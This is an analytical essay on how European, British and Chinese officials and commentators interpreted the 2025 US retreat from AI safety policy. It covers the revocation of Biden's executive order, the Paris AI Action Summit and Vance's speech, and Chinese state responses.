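# How other countries read the 2025 US retreat from AI safety policy

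## What the United States had signalled before 2025

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of diplomacy in 2023, when governments began publicly asking whether the most capable systems could help someone build a biological weapon, mount a major cyberattack or escape human control. The American position mattered most because American companies built most of those systems. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the main executive order on AI risk, which his predecessor Joe Biden had signed about fifteen months earlier. Within weeks his government declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, and in June it removed the word "safety" from the name of the federal body that tests AI models. In 2026 it partly reversed course, asking developers for early access to their strongest models and agreeing to talks on AI with China.

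Officials, scholars and journalists in China, Europe and elsewhere used each of these steps to judge how seriously Washington took the chance of an AI catastrophe. They had held different beliefs beforehand, so each step surprised some of them more than others.

### Signals, costs and estimates

Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI contributes to very large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

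Foreign observers cannot directly see what a government believes, so they infer its beliefs and intentions from signals, meaning its acts and statements. A speech about the dangers of AI is a weak signal, because a government that cared nothing about the dangers could give the same speech. A costly signal is one that a government without the belief would be unlikely to send, because the drawbacks would be too great. It might have to spend money, quarrel with a powerful industry or give a rival an advantage.

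Finally, an estimate of US concern is an observer's judgement of how likely the US government is to make real sacrifices to reduce catastrophic risk. The judgement is about conduct, so an observer can think American officials are entirely sincere and still hold a low estimate, if he expects some other aim to take priority whenever it conflicts with reducing that risk.

### The executive order of October 2023

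Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it concerned fraud, discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI, but it also addressed catastrophic risk through its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined this as a large model, useful across many contexts, that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if safeguards made its commercial version refuse dangerous requests.

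Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to require information from companies that were building such models or intended to. The companies had to keep reporting to the government on their training runs and how they secured them, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its dangerous behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished its guidance on such tests, companies had to hand over any results they already had on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of AI to influence events, and the possibility that a model might copy itself.

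Under the interim thresholds, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

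The order signalled some commitment because it burdened American companies and researchers and drew opposition at home. Biden used the Defense Production Act to compel the country's leading industry to disclose test results. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that some Republicans in Congress called this a misapplication of the law. The order also required agencies that funded life-science research to make it a condition of funding that laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who followed a screening framework.

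But the order's reporting section only required companies to submit information, and did not limit what they could train or release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to establish the reporting requirements, but as ARI noted, the administration left office without publishing a final version. Any later president could also cancel the order with a signature, and the next one did.

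In his executive order on AI, Biden treated competitors both as partners in safety and as customers to monitor. He promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

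### The institute, the summits and the network

Two days after the signing, the British government opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a declaration committing them to identify AI safety risks of shared concern. At the summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) to evaluate the risks of frontier models and promised a formal partnership with its British counterpart, Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters. The institute's tasks extended beyond catastrophic risks to authenticating AI-generated content and reducing algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

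The institute's legal basis would become important in 2025. The Commerce Department's release naming Elizabeth Kelly as first director, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, described the institute as a means of carrying out the department's duties under the executive order. ARI pointed out, however, that the department had created the institute inside NIST under authority it had long held, so revoking the order would not by itself close the institute. Members of both parties sponsored bills to authorize and fund the institute, but it had no statute of its own at the start of 2025.

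On 29 August 2024 US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, do joint research on evaluating and reducing their risks, and suggest safety improvements to the companies in close collaboration with the British institute. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The companies did give access to unreleased models, which has some value. But the agreements are fairly weak evidence of the government's commitment, because the companies were willing to sign them. More than 45 industry, research and civil-society groups, with backers including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, even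 lobbied for the institute's authorization. The agreements therefore could not show whether Washington would have gone ahead if its industry had objected.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries, not including China, and the European Union adopted a declaration, and sixteen AI companies pledged to develop the technology safely. Raimondo published the institute's strategy and announced a network of similar bodies abroad. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she spoke of "the very real dangers of AI" and said she wanted the rules for it "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". An ally could take that as an invitation, but an official in Beijing probably could not.

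The international network of institutes began work in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul text from which the network grew, but Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave the last place to Kenya, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Washington think tank CSIS. The British technology site Silicon UK, in *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024), noted the absence of China, which had attended Bletchley a year before.

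The network's first results were modest. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran its first joint test on an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general academic knowledge, invented answers and performance across languages. The test was a pilot, mostly to study method, and found, for instance, that small differences in procedure could change the scores. None of the three topics bears directly on weapons or loss of control. The same fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, announced a separate American taskforce to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber capabilities. US AISI led it, with staff and expertise from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. Part of its stated purpose was to keep adversaries from misusing American technology. The taskforce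 is better evidence of concern about catastrophe than anything the network did, but it was a domestic national-security project.

### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first Track 1 talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to bring their experts together. Track 1 talks are between governments, unlike Track 2 talks, which are between experts who do not speak for their governments.

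The United States and China published separate accounts of their first intergovernmental meeting on AI. The US National Security Council's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the exchange "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to the Chinese account, carried by the state broadcaster CGTN as *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and repression" against China in the field. The meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement, as China-US Focus noted in *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The newsletter Geopolitechs summed up the Chinese readout as "very limited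 consensus".

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump's election, and both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

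The American and Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting differ slightly on AI. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety. The first Chinese readout, printed beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, omits that clause but keeps the promotion of "AI for good and for all". The clause appears a day later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Beijing therefore accepted the safety language, though it did not lead with it.

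The nuclear commitment was a weak signal of American concern because Washington gave up nothing in Lima that it had planned to keep. Sullivan more or less conceded this. *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) reports him explaining that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and calling the statement "a good place to start". The Americans had also wanted such a commitment for some time. On the eve of the Geneva talks, *AI dialogue* (Table.Media, 2024) reported that they were urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The commitment placed no duty on any frontier developer, but it did show that Beijing would agree to a specific limit.

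### How observers abroad took it

European governments responded to the American steps mostly through actions. The European Commission, France and the United Kingdom put their testing offices into a network with an American chair and joined in the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). British staff helped to run the network's first test, and the British institute was to work with US AISI on feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. It is fair to infer that these partners took the American concern to be real, or real enough to build on, but their actions do not prove it. The mission statement contains no judgement of American motives, and a small testing office had good reason to join whatever it thought of them, because the Americans were closest to the companies that built the models. These documents do not record how confident the Europeans were that the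 concern was real.

Chinese commentators were much more explicit, and they repeatedly mentioned chips. The Biden administration had restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips and of the tools for making them. Its officials described this policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight controls on a short list of technologies.

The day after the Geneva talks, *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024), a column in Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, contrasted the dialogue with those controls. Its argument in effect follows the logic of costly signals. Biden had a reason to hold the talks even if he had no concern about AI, because he needed to show voters in an election year that he could steady relations with China. An American official had already ruled out any technical collaboration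 or joint work on frontier research. Meanwhile, Washington was blocking China's access to technology and, according to press reports, considering restrictions on exports of closed AI models such as ChatGPT. The columnist accepted that AI carried risks and that the two countries ought to cooperate on them, but complained that Washington wanted China to "dance to the tune" of the United States while it held China down.

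This argument is right that talks required little sacrifice and that the chip controls lost American companies sales. But the controls reveal little about whether Washington feared an AI catastrophe, because a government that feared one and distrusted Beijing would restrict chips, and so would a government that cared only about staying ahead. They show more clearly that Washington would accept lost sales but not the loss of its lead over China. Chinese observers mainly wanted to know whether the United States would give up some of that lead for safety, a question British officials did not need to ask, so it was reasonable for the Chinese to put a low estimate on the American commitment to safety.

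Xi told Biden in Lima that countries must match their words with actions, and that it would undermine trust if the American side "always says one thing but does another". He also said that "small yard, high fences" was no way for a major country to behave, which New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) took as a direct reference to the export controls. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, read the complaint as a standard talking point and considered the nuclear line the notable development in the American readout.

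Opinion in the Chinese press varied. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), a report for the official newspaper China Daily, quoted experts who welcomed the Geneva talks as a positive sign, though the first of them worked at an institute in Washington. An analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2024) treated China's "stern stance" on the restrictions as a key point of its readout and warned that the two governments could not keep AI talks separate from the rest of their relationship.

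What Chinese writers published is also an imperfect guide to what they thought. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay from after the change of government in Washington, argues that prominent people avoid contradicting the Party line and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but can say what they believe where the leadership has not settled its view. The line on relations with the United States is usually settled, so the Global Times column is better evidence of what was acceptable to say than of private opinion. Scientists had more latitude on the risks themselves, and could take catastrophic risk seriously while still expecting little of Washington. Huang Tiejun, who has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful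 than GPT-4.

Biden's officials continued to support restrictions on AI technology until they left office. Sullivan said in November 2024 that they were urging the incoming administration to keep the export controls. Shortly before the handover, they issued new rules on AI technology that, according to ARI, put most countries under restriction by default.

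## The revoked order and the Paris summit as Europe and Britain read them

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI together with 77 other orders and memoranda from the previous four years. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the AI order fifty-ninth, between one about COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one about sanctions over the West Bank. Its opening explanation covers diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, but doesn't mention AI. A president who wanted to undo his predecessor's work would have included the AI order whatever he thought about catastrophic risk. Foreign observers could therefore learn little about Trump's view of that risk from the revocation alone.

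The replacement, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), came three days later and was more informative because it dealt only with AI. It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan to that end. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might stand in the way, which the agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind. The order called for AI systems free of "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though a generous reading of "national security" could include them.

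Much of Biden's AI policy did not end at once. But Trump had also frozen new federal rules pending review, and according to ARI the freeze covered Biden's unfinished reporting rules for frontier developers and cloud companies. Documents that agencies had already published, such as NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, were likely to survive. ARI also expected that a pilot scheme providing researchers with computing power would continue, possibly until January 2026, though perhaps without new projects. The memoranda on the government's own use of AI stayed in place for the moment, but Trump had given his budget office 60 days to rewrite them.

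US AISI, which did not depend on the order, also survived. ARI warned that the institute had lost its underlying justification and would face close scrutiny, and expected it to be renamed at the very least. Overall, ARI judged the revocation's immediate impact to be limited. When governments met in Paris less than three weeks later, the United States still had a body that tested frontier models and chaired the international network of institutes. But it no longer had a policy of compelling developers to report to the government, and its delegation did not include US AISI's technical staff.

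### What the governments in Paris signed

France held the third global AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. Britain had capped attendance at the Bletchley summit at 100 people representing 30 countries. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the French brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made agreement harder but helped France attract investors. They also renamed the event from a safety summit to an "action" summit, meaning one about putting AI to use.

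Safety was marginal in the official programme. Shortly before Paris, about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published the International AI Safety Report, a product of the Bletchley summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, recalls in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers put discussion of the report in a back room. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank, published his commentary. Companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks got no session to present them, and outside groups hastily arranged presentations in hotels around the city. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, another RUSI commentary, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for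 France, dismissed existential risks as science fiction.

The summit's closing text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. In the version published by Canada's Prime Minister, the signatories list six priorities: access to AI for poorer countries and communities, openness and trustworthiness, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on work, environmental sustainability, and international coordination. They welcome an observatory on AI's energy use, announce a platform for public-interest AI, and recognise a need for a network to study AI's effects on jobs.

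The statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement. The governments did not extend the Bletchley work on identifying shared risks.

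The text was already this thin before the American vice-president, JD Vance, spoke at the summit. Transformer, a British-run newsletter on AI policy, obtained a draft dated 30 January, and its article *Leaked* reported that the draft barely mentioned AI risks and that American officials looked unlikely to sign it. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) noted that critics found the draft vague and lacking in accountability. On 7 February the EU's member governments received a version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), that had no passage on catastrophic risk and differs from the final text in only one sentence of substance. In that sentence the participants claimed to have "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, but in the final text they only took note of discussions in other forums.

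Accounts differ on how many signed. CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 63. The Canadian page lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. The Élysée had told reporters that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, which probably explains the differences. The Canadian list includes all 27 EU members, China, India and Japan. Every founding member of the international network of institutes signed except the United States and the United Kingdom, the two that Ó hÉigeartaigh judged to have the strongest technical expertise on AI security.

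### Vance's speech and the American refusal

Vance spoke on 11 February, on his first trip abroad as vice-president. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he began, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said AI safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years before, and that he had come to talk about opportunity.

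He made four points: the United States would keep its AI the world's gold standard and be the partner of choice for other countries; excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off; American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not be used for authoritarian censorship; and AI would create jobs. He attacked two European laws, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. He was also troubled by reports that foreign governments might tighten their rules on American technology companies, and said America "cannot and will not accept" that. With a Chinese vice-premier sitting a few yards away, the vice-president also warned against partnership with authoritarian regimes that export cheap technology.

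Later in the speech, Vance said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line the American blogger thezvi quotes in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. Critics repeated it more than any other. Vance added that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the people or the company.

Observers can learn more from a speech that mocks safety than from one that praises it, because mocking safety makes it harder for a government to ask its companies for sacrifices later. They therefore had reason to lower their estimate of US concern after hearing Vance. It is harder to judge by how much, because he used the word "safety" loosely. The laws he attacked by name govern online content and privacy, and have little to do with weapons or loss of control. CSIS read the speech mostly as a warning to Europe against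 regulation. thezvi read it as opposition to precautions of any kind, though he was also confident that some people inside the administration disagreed with it.

The United States then declined to sign the statement and gave no reason at the time, so journalists and analysts suggested their own. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, pointed to the complaints about regulation in Vance's speech. CSIS wrote that the Americans had reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh also mentions wide speculation that the language on diversity was a reason. A column in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, attributed the refusal to growing fear of China, whose company DeepSeek had just released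 a model comparable to the best American ones. Fear of China would be an odd reason to reject such a mild text, but the other explanations fit the rest of the new administration's conduct. On his first day Trump had explained his list of revocations by denouncing diversity programmes and "climate extremism", and the Paris statement contained a good deal about inclusion and climate.

One reported reason does concern catastrophic risk. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the Brussels think tank the European Policy Centre, Torchio (2025) wrote that the American delegation had specifically objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. She names no source. Ó hÉigeartaigh traces the same three items to a report in The Times on the first day of the summit, but in his account the United States had *stipulated* that the statement must not mention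 them.

The difference matters because the drafts of 30 January and 7 February contain nothing on existential risk to which a delegation could object. Either the Americans had made their demand earlier and got their way, or they were trying to prevent an addition that nobody in charge of the text was planning. They failed on the other two points, as the signatories kept the references to the UN's Global Digital Compact and General Assembly resolutions and the passages on sustainability and energy. If the administration had asked for all three omissions and got only one, it might well have refused to sign because of the other two.

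If The Times was right, the demand was more revealing than the American refusal or the speech, because it would mean that officials had singled out the gravest risks and tried to keep governments from acknowledging them together. But the European accounts rest on a single newspaper report, and two commentaries that repeat it add no confirmation. The report also does not show that Washington was responsible for the omission. The French organisers had called existential risk science fiction from the platform and hung a similar slogan in the hall, so they had reason to leave it out without American pressure.

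### Why Britain stayed out

British officials also refused to sign the declaration, but gave nearly the opposite explanation. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The Americans reportedly thought it said too much about subjects other than security.

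Britain's other decisions at the summit are consistent with this. It joined a coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity, according to a Guardian report that the Irish Examiner republished as *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. It would not have joined the coalition if it had refused to sign the declaration out of hostility to environmental language. Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons or position. He also said Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest, which does not explain the refusal.

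The British cabinet also continued to warn openly of catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that the world must avoid it "at all costs". No American official quoted from the summit gave a similarly strong warning.

There are still reasons to doubt the official account. A government can easily have a spokesman give a reason that isn't its real one, and Britain had an obvious interest in good relations with the new administration. Oxford scholars writing in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* thought the refusal came partly from strategic alignment with the United States. Campos and Touzet were more charitable, suggesting that the refusal, together with Britain's continued spending on AI safety research, could be read as willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley.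 Both motives may have played a part. Nobody offered Starmer a text with stronger language on national security, which would have distinguished the two motives by making him choose between signing, in line with his stated objection, and siding with the Americans.

Andrew Dudfield of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact said that Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI.

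### What a refusal could show

Someone who saw only the news headlines could reasonably have drawn a simpler conclusion, that Washington had walked away from a pact against AI disasters. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) used the word "safety" in its headline, although the article describes a statement on "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI. In the British trade press, Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* went further, reporting that the international consensus on regulating the safe use of AI "looks to have been shattered". In Pakistan, Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) carried the BBC's report of an international agreement that the two countries had not signed.

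An American government deeply worried about catastrophic risk would have found nothing in the statement that reduced the risk, and it might have feared that signing would endorse a summit that had pushed the subject aside. The commentator Daniel Eth argued along these lines. He wrote that the United States should not sign if reports of the leaked draft were accurate, and afterwards he was proud that it and Britain had not. thezvi agreed that Britain had refused for the right reason but thought the Americans had refused for the wrong one.

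Like those who wanted existential risk on the agenda, some who wanted it off thought that signing would have helped to keep it off. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* treats existential risk as far-fetched and welcomes its disappearance from the agenda. It expresses regret that the United States and Britain did not sign, because their signatures could have helped to push such worries aside for good.

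A worried government would therefore be about as likely to refuse as an indifferent one, so the refusal should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of US concern about catastrophe. Observers could learn something from it about how the administration regarded multilateral statements and language about inclusion. Their case for lowering the estimate had to rest on the policy of dominance in Executive Order 14179, Vance's remarks and, for those who believed it, the report in The Times.

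### The expert readings

In a commentary published on 14 February and subtitled "Au Revoir, global AI Safety?", Torchio saw the refusals as a sign of "stark changes in the narrative" on AI safety and of a "crisis of multilateralism", with Trump's politics weakening international agreement on AI. She put only part of the blame on Washington, writing that a race for dominance between the United States and China was pulling governments away from safety and that the Paris declaration contained no substantial safety commitments, even though the International AI Safety Report had just come out.

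Her advice to the EU treats American indifference partly as an opportunity. She says Europe could attract talent by caring about the environmental and social harms of AI that Washington disregarded. She also thinks it should continue the summits with partners such as Brazil, India and China, which had acknowledged the risks, and stand by its laws despite attacks from Vance and Elon Musk. Her argument is mostly about whether the United States would cooperate and tolerate European regulation. Her only direct evidence on whether it feared a catastrophe, which is a separate question, is the unsourced claim about what the delegation had objected to.

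Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the AI safety community had assumed the Paris hosts would respect what Bletchley had begun even if priorities shifted, and that "many of us, myself included" had underestimated how fast politics was moving. Discussion of risk, he wrote, had been "not so much deprioritised as excised". He proposed taking the security risks of frontier models out of the summits and handling them in a separate, narrower process run by technical and security experts. Vance objected to burdensome regulation across society, and a process confined to the most advanced models would threaten Vance's vision less, so Ó hÉigeartaigh thought American support "should be more easily achieved with a narrower focus", perhaps through shared worries about criminals and other non-state groups using powerful models.

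That amounts to a moderate estimate of US concern, higher than the mood in Paris suggested. It rests on an argument about interests rather than on anything American officials had said. His main evidence was the institutes, since British and American testers were still collaborating. He hoped the network might later bring in other allies. If the Americans dissolved their institute or ended the joint testing, his proposal would lose most of its basis.

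Campos and Touzet paid still less attention to Washington. They described the summit as a setback for managing AI risk, blamed the French agenda, and did not mention the American refusal. To avoid what they called an "AI safety winter", they looked to a partnership between Britain and the EU, each presenting itself as a champion of safe AI. They also suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier models and one for AI in the public interest. As a precedent they cited the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear power, which brought technical experts together around civilian uses and so helped create a forum that could discuss danger during the Cold War.

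Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* was harsher. It criticised Macron first, for turning a safety summit into a showcase for French companies such as the model developer Mistral, then Vance for his "jingoistic accelerationism", and then France for failing to help the United States and China towards an agreement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already told the newsletter that leaving catastrophic risk out of the draft, which the Americans would later reject, was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

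Opinion was mixed. The Oxford ethicists who suspected Britain of aligning with Washington welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric, because they thought the declaration paid proper attention to human rights, inclusion and the future of work. They too were disappointed in the Americans, but for a different reason.

European leaders said less than the experts about American motives, at least in public. Macron answered Vance on regulation in a closing speech that Vance did not stay to hear, arguing that people needed rules if they were to trust AI and not reject it. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke immediately after Vance, who had already left. CSIS saw his exit as a symbol of how far apart the two sides were on AI policy, but noted that her message was oddly close to his. Some European officials told CSIS privately that they were considering asking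 for an end to the summits, so as to concentrate on existing UN bodies and agreements. They were disappointed by the summits' lack of results, and Washington was only partly responsible for that disappointment.

### Europe's own change of course

European actions that week complicate the view that the US broke with a European consensus at the Paris summit. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Playing on Trump's slogan about oil drilling, he joked that France, with its nuclear power stations, had only to "plug, baby, plug". He described a European model of AI that protected intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS pointed out that he had not framed it around fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness, which had been the basis of the European Commission's AI policy since 2020.

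Von der Leyen then promised €50 billion in public money on top of €150 billion that a group of companies had pledged, and said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". Both she and Macron promised to cut red tape. CSIS concluded that the Trump administration clearly agreed with Macron's shift of emphasis from rights and risks to opportunity and investment.

The Commission was also planning to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation. thezvi took this as proof that the EU was retreating even from steps it had already planned, and Torchio urged the EU to keep the proposal. The planned withdrawal is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because the directive was only a proposal and dealt far more with lawsuits after ordinary harm than with preventing a disaster.

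Rules for frontier developers are a better comparison, and on these Europe and the United States were moving in different directions. Under the EU's AI Act, which had become law in 2024, experts were drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models, and Campos and Touzet found promising advances on risk management in the first drafts. In Washington, the proposed reporting rule had stalled and the order behind it had been revoked. European leaders now talked much like Vance about growth and red tape, but they had not dismantled their main law on AI. An observer in Brussels could fairly judge that the United States was less concerned than Europe, if he based this on the legislation and not on who had signed in Paris.

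Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CSIS listed the change among the signs that AI safety was disappearing from official language, and reported widespread rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon follow. Campos and Touzet, by contrast, counted the renamed institute among Britain's continued investments in sound governance. The word "security" also matched Britain's reason for refusing to sign the summit declaration. It covers biological weapons and cyberattacks more naturally than loss of control, but Kyle had treated loss of control as a danger to be avoided at all costs, so the new name alone is poor evidence that the government had stopped worrying about it.

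By the summer the vocabulary had changed well beyond Paris. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, found that the word "safety" did not appear in the statement on AI that the G7 group of rich democracies issued at its summit in Alberta. He took the omission as typical of a broader shift in multilateral discussion of AI. But G7 statements need the agreement of every member, including the United States, so the wording cannot show how far the Europeans wanted the omission and how far they accepted it to get American agreement. The Paris statement, which the Americans did not sign, is somewhat better evidence of what the Europeans wanted, though if The Times was right, the Americans had tried to shape that text too.

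## Chinese readings at the time of the Paris summit

China signed the Paris statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Chinese officials, journalists and scholars commented often that week on American conduct, mainly on technology restrictions, hegemony and attempts to divide the world by ideology. Hardly any argued that Washington had stopped worrying about an AI catastrophe, although they could have cited the revoked order and Vance's speech as evidence.

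### Officials

China sent Zhang Guoqing as Xi Jinping's special representative. Zhang is a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. The Foreign Ministry announced the trip on 7 February, and Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* gave as background a joint statement that China and France had issued in May 2024. China therefore probably sent someone of his rank at least as much out of courtesy to the French hosts as to send a message about the United States.

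Zhang spoke on 10 February, the day before Vance, so he was not responding to Vance's speech. According to *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, he promised that China would work with others to "promote development, safeguard security" and share the results. He also recommended the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi put forward in October 2023, and invited foreign developers to a conference in Shanghai. The report contains no criticism of the United States and nothing specific about catastrophic risk. Macron met Zhang the same day and, according to the report, reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy", the usual French phrase for not depending too much on Washington.

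China's official response to the American refusal came on 12 February, when an AFP reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the US position at the summit and Vance's remark that authoritarian regimes use AI to control their citizens. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), the spokesman replied that China took AI safety and security seriously and wanted the technology open-sourced and widely accessible. He added that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference", stretching the concept of national security too far, and politicising trade and technology. He did not comment on the refusal itself or on whether Washington cared about the dangers of AI.

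At the same briefing, Guo criticised the United States on other subjects. He said that its tariffs severely violated World Trade Organization rules and that it should "take a hard look at itself" over the origins of COVID-19. But when AFP gave him an easy opening to call Washington reckless about AI, he didn't take it. He may have had no instructions on the point, or the accusation might have been awkward because the statement China had just signed contained almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Asked earlier about the summit, Guo had said that signing showed China's "positive attitude" towards developing and governing AI. He also noted that the text mentioned a Chinese-sponsored UN resolution and the AI conference that China would host later that year.

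### State media

The closest Chinese state media came to complaining about safety was CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025), which relied on criticism from Westerners. It quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted "greater focus and urgency" on several topics. But Amodei was criticising the summit itself, whose closing text China had signed. The only explanation CGTN gave for the American refusal to sign was Vance's own argument against regulation.

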